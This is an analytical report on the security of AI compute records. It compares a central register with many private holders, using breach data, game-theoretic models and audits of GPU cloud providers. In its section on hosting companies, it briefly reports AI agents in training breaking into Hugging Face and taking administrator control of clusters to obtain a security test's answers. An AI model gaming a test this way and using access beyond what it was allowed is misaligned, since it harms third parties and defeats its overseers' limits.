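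The 2019 paper also explains the upper limit by noting that the largest possible breach depends on the largest existing collection of data. Edwards and colleagues mention the theft of 80 million records from the health insurer Anthem and of background checks on 21.5 million US federal employees, both disclosed in 2015. Neither theft could have been that large if no single organization had held that many records. A central register of compute records would raise the limit in the same way. Splitting the records among many holders doesn't rule out a large accumulation, though, because thieves and traders combine what they have. Wheatley and colleagues cite one collection of 773 million items assembled from many separate breaches.

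The most directly relevant evidence for choosing between one store and many is how an organization's losses vary with its size. An early study, *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2008), found that breach sizes followed much the same distribution at large and small organizations. With more data, Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found a clear effect of size. They compared 4,950 companies listed on US stock exchanges, 400 of which had a recorded breach, and measured size by market value. Nine of the ten largest companies had at least one breach. Breach frequency scaled as company size to the power 0.6, and the size of the largest breaches scaled as company size to the power 0.66.

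A company fifty times the size of another would have about 50^0.6, or 10.5, times as many breaches. That fits the claim that a bigger prize draws more attacks, but fifty small companies with the same combined size would together have nearly five times as many breaches as the large one. The large company's worst breaches would be about 50^0.66, or 13, times as big as a small company's. Multiplying the two gives roughly 138 times the loss of one small company, so the large company would lose nearly three times as many records as the fifty small ones combined.

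These figures count actual breaches, so they already reflect any extra protection large companies buy. On average, that protection did not offset the extra attention they attract. The estimate is rough because it combines the frequency of all breaches with the size of the largest ones, and because market value measures a company's worth rather than how much data it holds. Large companies may also be more likely to notice and report breaches.

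The same data also count against the claim that one successful intrusion exposes everything. If it did, the largest breaches at a company fifty times the size would be fifty times as big, but they are only 13 times as big. Wheatley and colleagues found that large companies often had small breaches, and that breach size stopped increasing with company value above $10 billion. They suggest that intruders usually get into one division with its own computer systems. Sony, for example, had separate breaches at its games network in 2011 and its film studio in 2014. A register could copy this structure by keeping its files in separate systems, though joining the files is usually a large part of the reason for building a register.

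### Equifax

The 2017 Equifax breach shows how much a thief can get when a large store lacks such barriers. Equifax is one of three large US credit bureaus. Lenders send these companies records of people's debts and payments, and the bureaus sell reports to banks, landlords and others who want to know whether someone is likely to pay.

On March 8, 2017, the US government's computer emergency team warned organizations about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, widely used software for building websites. A fix was already available. The next day, Equifax's security staff sent the warning to more than 400 employees and told them to install the fix within 48 hours. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found in *Actions Taken by Equifax and Federal Agencies in Response to the 2017 Breach* (2018) that the mailing list was out of date and the people responsible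 for installing the fix did not get the message. Equifax then scanned its systems for the flaw but missed it on a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files.

Intruders used the flaw to enter that website's systems and began taking data on May 13. According to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), by the majority staff of the House Oversight Committee, the intruders found a file of unencrypted user names and passwords that opened 48 databases unrelated to the website. They sent about 9,000 queries and found personal information 265 times.

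Equifax had a device that should have caught the theft by inspecting encrypted traffic as it left the network. The device needed a valid digital certificate, an electronic credential that must be renewed, and the certificate had expired. The House staff report says the device had been inactive for 19 months, while the GAO says the certificate expired about ten months before the breach. When employees installed a new certificate on July 29, they almost immediately saw suspicious traffic from the theft, which had gone unnoticed for 76 days.

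Equifax disclosed the breach on September 7. The stolen data included names, birth dates and Social Security numbers. The GAO counted at least 145.5 million people affected, the House staff report 148 million, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about 147 million. In July 2019 the FTC announced a settlement of at least $575 million, which could rise to $700 million if consumers' claims used up the initial compensation fund. That is about $4 to $5 per person affected.

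In February 2020, US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft. China denied involvement. If the charges are right, the case supports the claim that a large store of data attracts capable attackers. But House staff concluded in their report that the breach was entirely preventable, and less skilled intruders could probably have used the same published flaw. Because barriers between databases were missing, a break-in at one website led to the loss of records on nearly half of the US population.

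Leaving records with private companies does not prevent large central stores. Equifax, a private company, held data on more than 820 million consumers and 91 million businesses worldwide, according to the House staff report. A chipmaker's sales file or a leading cloud provider's customer database could already be such a store.

Having three credit bureaus did not limit the damage either. Experian and TransUnion keep files on mostly the same people as Equifax, and the records are largely duplicated rather than divided among the three, so a thief who wants most Americans' personal details needs to break into only one bureau. Compute records would be in the same position if a government had three agencies keep full copies of a chip register, or if several large contractors each received the whole file to check it for signs of smuggling.

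### The chemical register

A closer parallel to a government register of compute records is the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a US database of facilities that held dangerous chemicals. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps other organizations defend their networks, ran it to keep terrorists away from those chemicals. Companies had to report their chemical holdings, their sites' vulnerabilities and their security measures. Some also submitted personal details of employees and visitors so that the government could check those people for terrorist ties.

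An intruder broke into this system between January 23 and 26, 2024, through a flaw in an Ivanti remote-access device. CISA (2024) told the affected companies in a June letter that the intruder had used the device several times over two days. It said investigators had found no sign of data leaving the system or of access beyond the device. The agency had encrypted all the information, and the intruder's kind of access did not expose the keys.

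An earlier notice to Congress from the Department of Homeland Security is less reassuring. Grassley (2025) attached it to a letter demanding more answers from CISA. The register held personal data on 506,191 people. CISA had found copies of the encryption keys in the same environment as the data, although it believed the system's design hid them from the intruder. The "antiquated" system gave investigators limited visibility, so despite the absence of evidence of theft, the agency could not rule out access or theft with high confidence.

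Still, the known outcome at CISA was much better than at Equifax. In both cases an intruder got through the outer defenses of a large central store, but Equifax had kept the passwords to other databases in an unencrypted file. Encryption at CISA probably prevented the loss of the whole data set. Keeping the encryption keys on a separate system would make that protection much more dependable for a compute register.

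The timing of the chemical case weakens the case for relying on expert management. On January 19, four days before the intrusion, CISA issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to protect themselves against the Ivanti flaws. CISA said it had complied quickly on its own systems. It had stopped collecting the files in July 2023 but still had submissions going back to 2007. Deleting records that no longer served a purpose would have left less to steal, however good the defenses were.

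### One well-funded store

Defenders of a central register reply that it can afford much better protection than dozens of separate companies. Much of the cost of security is fixed. If a team that watches for intruders day and night costs $2 million a year, fifty companies would spend $100 million a year on separate teams, while a single register would need only one. Most small companies would go without. A single owner can also install an urgent fix once, without relying on fifty companies to read the same warning. Some evidence suggests that central management reduces breaches.

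AI may strengthen this reply, since a well-staffed organization can use the same models to find its own weaknesses. In two weeks, engineers and security staff at the AI Security Institute used several leading models to find and fix a number of real problems in a test version of its research platform. One of these would have let an intruder impersonate other users. A small reseller of AI chips is unlikely to have people who can do the same.

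Officials are less sure that defenders will gain the advantage. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defender's mistake can shut down a working system, while an attacker whose attempt fails can usually try another target. A register faces this disadvantage as much as a small company does, although the register can at least hire people to check what the AI proposes.

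A large budget doesn't guarantee good protection. Equifax was a multibillion-dollar company, and it failed to keep a mailing list current and renew a certificate. The trend that Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette found gives a rough estimate of the risk. If a register behaved like a company fifty times the size of each private holder, it would lose nearly three times as many records as the fifty holders together. To match their expected share of records exposed, it would have to lose almost two thirds fewer records than an ordinary company of its size. Strong encryption, separate storage for the keys and barriers between databases could plausibly achieve that, but a government would need to pay for them every year, not only when the register opened.

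The reply is much stronger if the aim is to avoid any breach. On the same trend, the register would have about a fifth as many breaches as the fifty companies together, even if it were protected no better than other organizations of its size. But both comparisons assume that the register replaces the companies' files. Normally it would not, and money spent on the register does not protect the copies that the companies keep.

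## The argument against many small holders

The companies keep their own files whatever a government does with a central register, and some of them will guard those files badly. Critics of spreading records claim that small holders spend too little on security, and that a single careless holder undoes the work of all the rest because a group is "only as secure as its weakest link". Economic models support the first claim fairly well, but the second is true of compute records only under certain conditions.

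### Why a holder may spend too little

A company that stores records about other people doesn't bear the full cost of a breach. Suppose a breach would cost a small cloud provider $1 million in lost business and legal fees, and its customers and the government another $4 million. A monitoring service for $150,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. That reduction is worth $80,000 a year to the provider, so the service looks like a waste of money to it, even though the reduction is worth $400,000 to everyone together.

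In *Economics*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, Anderson (2020) blames many security failures on this gap between the people who guard a system and the people who suffer when it fails. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers similarly warns in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such spillovers may make it rational for companies to spend less on security than would be best for society.

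The gap between what a company loses in a breach and the harm the breach does to others exists at large companies too, but it is probably wider at small ones. A reseller worth $2 million can't lose more than $2 million, however much harm its stolen files do.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Holders may also spend too little because they rely on one another. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modeled a group whose members each decide how much effort to put into a shared defense. Member i gets this expected payoff:

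P(F) × vᵢ − cᵢ × xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the member's effort, cᵢ is the cost of each unit of effort, and vᵢ is what a working defense is worth to that member. P is the probability that the defense works, and it depends on F, the group's combined protection. Varian considered three ways of combining the efforts:

- Total effort: F = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: F = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: F = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

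A city wall can illustrate all three cases. In the total effort case, the wall's strength depends on the combined work of everyone who builds it. In the weakest link case, the enemy climbs over at the lowest point. In the best shot case, there are several walls, one behind the other, and only the highest matters.

To see how much the choice of F matters, suppose there are fifty members, a working defense is worth 10 to each, and a unit of effort costs 1. Suppose the chance of failure is e^(−F), so each extra unit of F cuts it by about 63%.

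With total effort, a member weighing only its own losses stops when another unit of effort would cost as much as the loss it prevents. This happens at 10 × e^(−F) = 1, a 10% chance of failure. Once the group's combined effort reaches that level, no member gains by adding more. But a failure would hurt all fifty members, so the best level for the group satisfies 50 × 10 × e^(−F) = 1, a 0.2% chance of failure. If members differ, the one with the most to gain per unit of cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. Best shot has the same shortfall in effort.

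In the weakest-link case, free riding is impossible, since anyone who slacks lowers the protection of the whole group, including their own. If all fifty members are alike and act separately, the best they can reach is again a 10% chance of failure. That is also the best level for the group, because raising the minimum by one unit takes an extra unit of effort from each of the fifty members. But if one member pays 5 per unit of effort instead of 1, that member stops at a 50% chance of failure, and the other 49 have no reason to do better. The best level for the group would be a 10.8% chance. Varian found that a legal standard of care, with damages owed by anyone who falls short of it, can support the better outcome, which is one argument for minimum security standards.

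Even a group of identical members may settle for poor security, because no member gains by exceeding the lowest effort in the group. As the group grows, members have more reason to doubt that everyone else is careful, which makes the problem worse. If each of fifty members independently has a 1% chance of neglecting security altogether, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one does, and careful members may decide that their own effort is pointless.

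### When the thief picks the weakest target

The weakest-link model assumes that one member's failure hurts everybody. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, added a game in which the attacker picks the least protected member and leaves the others alone. They call it the weakest-target game. Suppose an attack comes with yearly probability p and costs its victim L. Each member chooses a level of protection e between 0 and 1, and full protection costs b. The yearly cost to a member is then:

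- pL + be for the member with the lowest protection
- be for everyone else

In the simplest version, protection only diverts the attack to another member. No set of fixed choices is stable. If everyone chooses 20% protection, any member can escape the attack by moving to 21%, so the members keep overtaking one another. When protection costs nearly as much as the expected loss pL, one member does better by spending nothing and accepting the risk. The others can then drop to just above zero, and the cycle repeats.

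The only equilibrium is one in which members choose their protection at random. If there are N members and insurance is too expensive to buy, the chance that a member chooses more protection than e is:

(1 − be / pL)^(1/(N − 1))

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of fifty companies is attacked and loses $1 million, so pL is $100,000, and full protection costs $200,000. The formula gives an average security budget of $98,000 per company, and only about two of the fifty would spend less than $90,000. The fifty together spend $4.9 million a year, although the group's expected loss is $100,000, since each attack has a single victim. On average, each company is no better off than if it had spent nothing and been the victim of every attack.

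Grossklags and colleagues found that members of a weakest-target game almost always spend more on protection than is best for the group, which is the opposite of the neglect that critics of small holders expect. A central planner would leave one member unprotected and have the others spend only a token amount. The paper suggests making the victim a decoy, a computer that its owner sets up to be attacked. For compute records, the decoy could be an invented cloud provider with invented customers.

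However, the race depends on companies fearing a breach. If most of the harm falls on customers, and a breach costs the company itself only $100,000, the average budget in the example drops to $9,800. A decoy also wouldn't distract a thief looking for one particular contractor's records.

In a more realistic version of the game, protection can also defeat the attack. Full protection by everyone is then a stable outcome as long as protection costs each member no more than insurance, meaning anything that limits the damage, such as backups. In a follow-up with unequal members, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) found that a single member with high protection costs is enough to make this outcome unstable. That member prefers insurance, the others see that they can spend less without becoming the weakest, and the race resumes.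 Backups are little help against the theft of compute records, since they can't make a stolen file secret again. Deleting old records is closer to insurance in the model's sense.

Both papers assume that members act rationally, know how large the risks are and decide at the same time. Real companies often don't know how well protected their competitors are, so the exact budgets matter less than the direction of the incentives.

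### Which case fits compute records

The answer depends on how the records are stored and what the thief, or the government, cares about.

| Situation | Closest case | Holder that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Several holders each have a full copy | Weakest link | The least protected |
| One holder's systems give access to the others' | Weakest link | The least protected |
| Any leak at all counts as a failure | Weakest link | The least protected |
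| Partitioned records, and the thief wants any one holder's files | Weakest target | The least protected |
| Partitioned records, and harm grows with the share stolen | Total effort | Each in proportion to its share |
| Partitioned records, and the thief needs the whole set | Best shot | The best protected |

Giving several holders full copies of the records makes a full breach more likely than it would be with the weakest holder alone, because a thief who fails there can still succeed at another. If three holders have independent yearly breach chances of 1%, 2% and 10%, the chance that at least one is breached, exposing all the records, is 12.7%.

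Connected systems have the same effect even if the records are partitioned. If a reseller's staff can log in to a chipmaker's sales database, a thief who steals one of their passwords may get the chipmaker's files as well. Likewise, if fifty companies upload records to a central register through accounts that can also read it, the register is about as secure as the most careless of the fifty. Accounts that can only add records would avoid this.

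The weakest-link argument doesn't hold where records are partitioned and systems are separate. A small provider with half a percent of the records can lose only that half percent, however bad its passwords are. A weak holder therefore adds to the expected share of records exposed only in proportion to what it holds. This resembles Varian's total effort case, but imperfectly, because one provider's security spending doesn't protect another's files and so nobody can free ride. Any underspending comes instead from the harm of a breach falling partly on outsiders.

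A thief who needs every part must breach even the strongest holder, so the chance of losing the whole set is no higher than that holder's chance of being breached. If 49 of 50 providers were certain to be breached and the last had a 2% chance, the chance of losing the whole set would be 2%.

Hoepman, in *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, rejects the phrase "weakest link" for a different reason. He argues that a well-designed system has several layers of defense, so it is not a chain. A burglar who picks the weakest lock in a house still has to get past the alarm. This argument applies within a single holder, and only if the layers work. Equifax had a device for inspecting outgoing traffic, but it was useless because its certificate had expired.

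Ordinary experience also counts against the phrase. Most internet users come to no harm in a given year, although many of them protect themselves badly. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft technical report, attributes this to the cost of attacking on a large scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

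*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* develops the point by calculating how hard it is to find profitable victims. Suppose one potential target in 10,000 would be profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Without such a feature, most vulnerable people escape attack because attackers can't identify them.

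Small holders of compute records can't take much comfort from that calculation. There are dozens of them rather than billions, and a company that rents out AI chips advertises the fact, so a thief already knows where to look. The calculation also leaves out foreign intelligence services, which may not be after money.

### Three large holders and 47 small ones

Partitioning limits what a weak holder can lose, but many weak holders together can still lose a lot. Suppose three large companies hold 75% of the records and each has a 1% yearly chance of a breach. The other 47 companies split the remaining 25% equally, and each has a 10% yearly chance. As in the earlier examples, the breach chances are illustrative, breaches are independent, and each breach exposes all of the holder's records.

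expected share exposed = 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%

chance of at least one breach = 1 − 0.99³ × 0.9⁴⁷ = 99.3%

The small companies hold a quarter of the records but account for about 77% of the expected exposure. Together they would average 4.7 breaches a year, each exposing about half a percent of all the records. The three large companies together would average one breach in 33 years, but it would expose a quarter of all the records.

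Halving the breach chance at the three large companies would lower the expected share exposed from 3.25% to about 2.9%. Halving it at the 47 small companies would lower the share to 2%. An official with a limited budget would therefore reduce exposure more by improving security at the small companies, unless improving 47 companies costs much more than improving three.

Now suppose a central register could replace all fifty private files. Its expected share exposed would equal its breach chance, so on that measure the register is safer only if that chance is below 3.25% a year. The break-even point is very different for other harm curves:

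| What the government wants to avoid | Register is safer if its breach chance is below |
|---|---|
| Any breach at all | 99.3% |
| Early harm (power 0.5) | 16.5% |
| Harm in step with the share exposed (power 1) | 3.25% |
| Late harm (power 2) | 0.30% |
| Whole-set loss | Practically zero |

A register with a 2% breach chance would therefore be the better choice if harm grows in proportion to the number of records stolen. If most of the harm comes from a nearly complete set, the same register would be more than six times as harmful as the fifty companies, even though 47 of them have poor security.

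All of these break-even points assume that the companies delete their files. If the register is an extra copy, as it normally would be, and has a breach chance of r, the expected share exposed becomes:

3.25% + r × 96.75%

Even an excellent register with a 1% chance of being breached would raise the figure to about 4.2%. A register that only adds a copy cannot lower the figure unless it leads the companies to protect their own files better. Poor security at small companies is therefore a reason to improve their security or take the records away from them, and copying the records to a safer place does neither.

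### Whether small companies are easier to breach

In the example, small companies are ten times as likely as large ones to be breached. But in general business surveys, larger businesses are more likely to report breaches. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months, compared with 65% of medium, 46% of small and 42% of the smallest ("micro") businesses.

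Those figures are a poor measure of data theft, because by far the most common incident was phishing, the use of fake messages to trick staff. In the survey's separate count of cyber crimes, 48% of large businesses had been victims of at least one, compared with 17% of micro businesses. But phishing dominated that count too, and only 3% of all businesses suffered any other kind. Large companies may also detect more of their incidents, since about 76% had a formal response plan, compared with 21% of micro businesses.

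US data show the same pattern. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 2025* (2025) put a typical organization's yearly chance of a significant incident at 9.3%. It found that smaller businesses have far more incidents in total because there are so many of them, but that per company, the largest corporations have a rate 620 times higher. The Office of Financial Research also found that larger firms face greater exposure and that very small firms have relatively good security scores.

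A company's chance of being breached depends on how often attackers try as well as on how well it defends itself. Small companies may have had fewer breaches mainly because few capable attackers targeted them. A small cloud provider with a sensitive customer list might attract more of these attackers, particularly as AI lowers the cost of an attack.

If the breach chances in the example are reversed, so that each of the three large companies has a 10% chance and each of the 47 small ones has a 1% chance, the expected share of records exposed rises from 3.25% to 7.75%, while the chance of at least one breach falls from 99.3% to 54.5%. Nearly all the expected exposure then comes from the large companies, and moving records to small holders would make them safer. The case against small holders therefore needs evidence that they are worse protected. Measurements of specialized GPU clouds, which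 mainly rent out AI chips, would be better evidence than surveys of businesses in general.

### Central management without central storage

Research on universities offers some support for putting one body in charge. Universities are a useful comparison because some let each department run its own computers, while others leave the decisions to a central office. *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2020) examined 504 US higher-education institutions over four years and found fewer breaches at those with centralized IT decisions. A university might centralize because it has just had a breach, so the study did not compare breaches with decisions made in the same year.

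The difference was larger at universities with a more varied mix of computer systems, and largest at public universities and those that do more research. The researchers' explanation, given in Maryland Smith Research's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), an article from their business school, is that a single department can rarely afford a security specialist, while a central office can share one among all departments. A central office that learns of a weakness in one place can also warn the others and install defenses everywhere. These advantages matter more when the systems are harder to understand.

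Chipmakers, resellers, data centers and cloud providers use many different systems, so by this reasoning they might benefit a good deal from shared expertise. But the study measured who makes decisions about computing, not where the data are stored. A university can have one security office and still keep its student files, medical records and research data on separate machines. The result therefore supports common management much more than it supports a central register, and a government could adopt common management while keeping the records separate.

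The finding is also only an association. Universities that centralize decisions may be better run in other ways, and the researchers counted breaches but did not show whether centralization makes each one smaller or larger. A university's central office can give orders to its departments, but fifty competing companies have no such office. A government would need legal powers, and probably inspectors, to play a similar role.

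Small companies might get some of the same benefit by hiring specialists. An earlier version of the research, *IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017), found that universities that outsourced their security were also less likely to have a breach, after correcting for differences between those that chose to outsource and those that didn't. A reseller with no security staff could hire such a firm and keep its records where they are. But if many resellers hire the same firm, a breach there could expose them all.

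## How well cloud providers and chip sellers protect their records

Some of the companies that hold compute records have let outsiders test their security. Between April and July 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, tested 25 cloud providers, most of them specialized GPU clouds. At several, a customer could see who the other customers were or how heavily they were using their chips.

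### What SemiAnalysis tested

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests on 32 clusters, or groups of linked servers, from the 25 providers. The testers worked from a customer's position. They compared the installed software with the oldest versions its makers still considered safe, checked whether the provider kept its customers apart, and interviewed providers and their customers about the parts they couldn't see. They started with simple checks for outdated software and went on to full security audits, which they gave the providers for free. Each failure they published was either a flaw that had already been public, in some cases for more than three years, or a setting the provider had got wrong.

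A cloud provider's customers share networks, storage and sometimes individual servers, so the provider has to build barriers between them. Some providers left management systems, storage or internal networks open, which let one customer see information about others. Some relied on a single software barrier between customers on the same server, which an attacker could get through using a published flaw. At one provider, a chain of small faults would have let a customer run programs on another customer's machines, as SemiAnalysis demonstrated in an afternoon using two accounts of its own.

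Only some of the exposed information consisted of compute records. Metadata shows which customers rent chips and how much they use them. A workload is the customer's own programs and data.

| What one customer could see or reach | Type | Compute record? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of other customers and their machines | Metadata | Yes |
| How busy the chips were, how many jobs ran, storage used | Metadata | Yes |
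| The clients of companies that resell the provider's servers | Metadata | Yes |
| Traffic to AI models that another customer ran for the public | Workload | No |
| Control of another customer's machines | Workload | No |

The worst exposure of compute records came through a dashboard that one provider gave SemiAnalysis to monitor its own four servers. The dashboard also showed another customer's server. The testers reported the mistake, investigated further and found that the dashboard used a credential that could read every customer's records. The provider had separated customers only in what the dashboard displayed. The records included live chip usage, project names and the number of jobs each customer was running. Among the customers were banks, telecom companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the test took place, one of the world's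 ten largest economies. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

These records showed that the agency rented AI chips, which company it rented them from and how heavily it used them, but not what it was computing. SemiAnalysis came across all of this while checking a dashboard. The case supports the assumption in the earlier calculations that one breach exposes everything a holder has, since a breach at this provider would have exposed all its usage records.

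On another provider's network, Nanos and colleagues could list 532 machine names and connection points, some of which identified other customers. They stopped there and told the provider what to change. On a third cluster, they were renting four machines but could find 80. That provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it finished setting it up. When machine names identify customers, a list of them shows roughly who the provider's customers are and how many machines each one uses.

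The workload failures could do more damage to the affected customers. The provider with the chain of faults ran some software that was more than two years out of date, and one of its customers sold access to AI models to the public. SemiAnalysis concluded that others on the same infrastructure could have read that customer's traffic and perhaps altered the models' answers. The provider fixed the problem only after several reminders over a few months. A central register of compute records would neither cause nor prevent this kind of loss, because it would contain no workloads.

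Some providers added a second barrier by running each customer's software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. At several of these providers, the testers broke through the inner barrier, but the virtual machine still contained them. They didn't try to break out of it, so its strength remains untested.

### How far to trust the results

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells research to chip buyers and investors, and the article promotes its cloud ratings and a free testing tool. When the firm launched the ratings, it stated in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) that its pay did not depend on how it rated any company. The providers' repairs are better evidence for the findings than that statement. In every case, SemiAnalysis either checked the repair itself or received written confirmation of it. One provider's marketing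 team twice asked the firm to remove or reword a finding from a November 2025 test, arguing that it could hurt the brand and that engineers had since fixed the fault. The team did not deny that the fault had existed.

The sample is a bigger problem, because the 25 providers were all willing to hand over a cluster for a public rating, and a company with poor security could decline. Some of those that took part in earlier rounds had also prepared for the test. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that after SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria on August 6, 2025, some providers patched critical flaws they had only just heard about. Both effects would make the tested clouds look safer than the rest of the market. However, a cluster set up in a hurry for a tester may be less secure than one that paying customers have used for months.

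The 2026 article also describes failures case by case without giving a rate for each kind, so a reader can't tell how many of the 25 providers exposed metadata, for example. SemiAnalysis tested the machines that customers rent and the systems around them, but did not try to get into the providers' office systems, which hold contracts, invoices and proof of customers' identity. How well a provider secures its dashboards may not reflect how well it protects its customer files.

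The repairs made these 25 providers safer than they were in April, but the improvement may not last. Only a handful monitored new security warnings automatically. Most of the others installed fixes on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Attackers can move faster than that. They broke into the US chemical register four days after the emergency directive about the flaw they used.

### Certificates and earlier ratings

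Many customers can't test a cloud provider themselves, so they ask for a certificate. The two most common are SOC 2, an outside auditor's report on a company's security controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues found a "long tail" of newer GPU clouds that had neither.

SemiAnalysis treated a certificate as the bare minimum in its November 2025 ratings. It rated 84 providers and gave 37 a medal, from bronze to platinum. The other 47 included companies that failed a basic requirement and companies whose service it couldn't test. A medal alone is a poor guide to security, because security was one of ten criteria, which also included price and network speed, and SemiAnalysis graded providers relative to one another.

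One result from that round is closer to a measurement. Nanos and colleagues showed that more than a dozen providers were vulnerable to one serious flaw for which Nvidia had already released a fix. That is at least 15% of the 84, and probably a higher share of those they tested for it. They found the same flaw at several providers again in 2026.

A certificate doesn't rule out this kind of neglect. SOC 2 Type I, the least demanding version, covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a particular date, while Type II covers whether they worked over a period of months. Neither requires the auditor to rent a server and try to see other customers' systems. In the 2026 tests, a provider with a bronze medal failed all four software version checks that SemiAnalysis displayed. It almost certainly held a certificate, since it could hardly have earned the medal without one.

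Certified providers may still have fewer breaches than uncertified ones. Finding out would require comparing actual thefts in the two groups, which SemiAnalysis has not done.

Paying outsiders to report security flaws may be a better sign of effort. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one specialized GPU cloud, Together, that did so in 2026. Microsoft and Google both offered six-figure sums for reports of the most serious flaws.

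### Whether the largest clouds are safe

According to Patel and colleagues, large companies mostly rent AI chips from the biggest cloud providers because they trust their security, and many have no checklist for testing it. The biggest providers do have more staff and better tools for keeping customers separate. Microsoft's cloud passed several of the version checks in the 2026 tests, but its Nvidia driver, the software that controls the chips, was older than the recommended minimum in both environments SemiAnalysis examined. An old driver isn't a breach, but SemiAnalysis criticized small providers for the same kind of lapse.

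Microsoft has also had a much more serious failure. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people who used its cloud. The hackers posed as legitimate users with a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016 and should have retired. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. One victim was Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. At the time of the board's report, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

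In 2019 the bank Capital One disclosed that an intruder had copied credit card applications and other information on about 106 million people in the United States and Canada from cloud storage it rented from Amazon. The intruder, a former Amazon employee, got in through a firewall the bank had misconfigured. Amazon maintained that its own systems had worked as designed, and it was Capital One that later paid an $80 million penalty to a US bank regulator.

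In both cases the thieves took data that customers had stored, not the cloud company's own files about its customers, so neither is a known theft of compute records from a large cloud. The Microsoft case shows that a capable attacker can get past the defenses of one of the biggest holders. The Capital One case matters for a central register because a government might well keep one on a commercial cloud. The government would then be a cloud customer, as Capital One was, and a failure by its own staff could expose the register. That risk is realistic, since KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2026 that a contractor for CISA, the agency that ran the chemical register, had put credentials for several highly privileged government accounts on Amazon's cloud in a public online repository.

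Smaller and more specialized computing services lost user records in 2026:

- Vercel, which hosts web applications, lost a limited amount of customer data in an intrusion that began at an outside supplier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026).
- GFN.am, which runs Nvidia's cloud gaming service in one region, had a breach between March 20 and 26. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce NOW Data Breach Affecting Regional Alliance Partner* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth among the exposed data.
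- Riken, the Japanese national research institute, may have lost the details of more than 4,000 users of its supercomputer Fugaku. Haslam (2026), in *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*, reported in November that investigators were still looking into it.

The Fugaku case comes closest to a theft of compute records, because a list of a national supercomputer's users shows who has access to a large amount of computing. It happened at a public institution, so public ownership evidently did not keep the list safe.

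Intruders can also gain administrator access to a hosting company's systems within days. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, to find the answers to a security test. According to a timeline by Nanos and colleagues, the agents started on July 9 and had administrator control of several clusters by July 11. Hugging Face detected and contained them on July 13. A thief with the same access might have reached customer records.

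### Chip distributors and server sellers

Distributors and server makers keep the sales records, which cover the part of the supply chain that smugglers exploit. The records are spread unevenly among these companies. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), analysts at the market research firm IDC, put Dell's share of worldwide server revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 16.5%, Super Micro's at 7.6% and Lenovo's at 4.6%. Manufacturers that sell directly to large buyers, mostly without a brand of their own, together had 50.2%. A thief with Dell's complete order files for that quarter would have had records of about a sixth of worldwide server sales by value. IDC's figures cover all servers, so the shares for AI servers may differ.

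#### Ingram Micro

Ingram Micro is one of the largest distributors of computer equipment. On July 3, 2025, it detected ransomware, software that locks systems until the victim pays. The company took its ordering systems offline, and for several days it could accept orders only by phone or email, and only in some countries. Ingram Micro's *Cybersecurity Incident* (2025) describes the gradual recovery, which was complete on July 10.

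An intruder also stole files from Ingram Micro on July 2 and 3, including employment and job application records with Social Security and passport numbers, according to the company's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) to the people affected. CRN's *Ingram Micro* reported that there were 42,521 of them, based on a filing with the Maine attorney general. The filing did not mention customers or business partners. A ransomware gang called SafePay claimed to have taken 3.5 terabytes, far more than personnel files would normally take up, and Ingram Micro has not described what else it lost.

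That silence doesn't prove the sales records are safe, because US breach notification laws mainly cover personal information, such as Social Security numbers. A file showing that a company bought 500 servers usually contains nothing that would require a public notice. Ingram Micro's chief executive promised in August 2025 to notify people if the company found that "personal information was affected", but made no similar promise about sales data.

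#### Avnet

An intruder stole data from Avnet, a distributor of electronic components with more than a million customers, by getting into rented cloud storage used by a sales tool for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In a statement quoted in CRN's *Avnet Confirms Data Breach Involving Internal Sales Tool Information*, the company said the data was mostly past sales records, potential sales and customers' contact details. Avnet's operations continued as normal.

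The news site BleepingComputer had received plain-text samples of the stolen data that contained sensitive information, although Avnet argued that the data would make little sense without Avnet's own software, which the intruder did not have. If the rest of the data is like the samples, the thief can read a history of who bought what.

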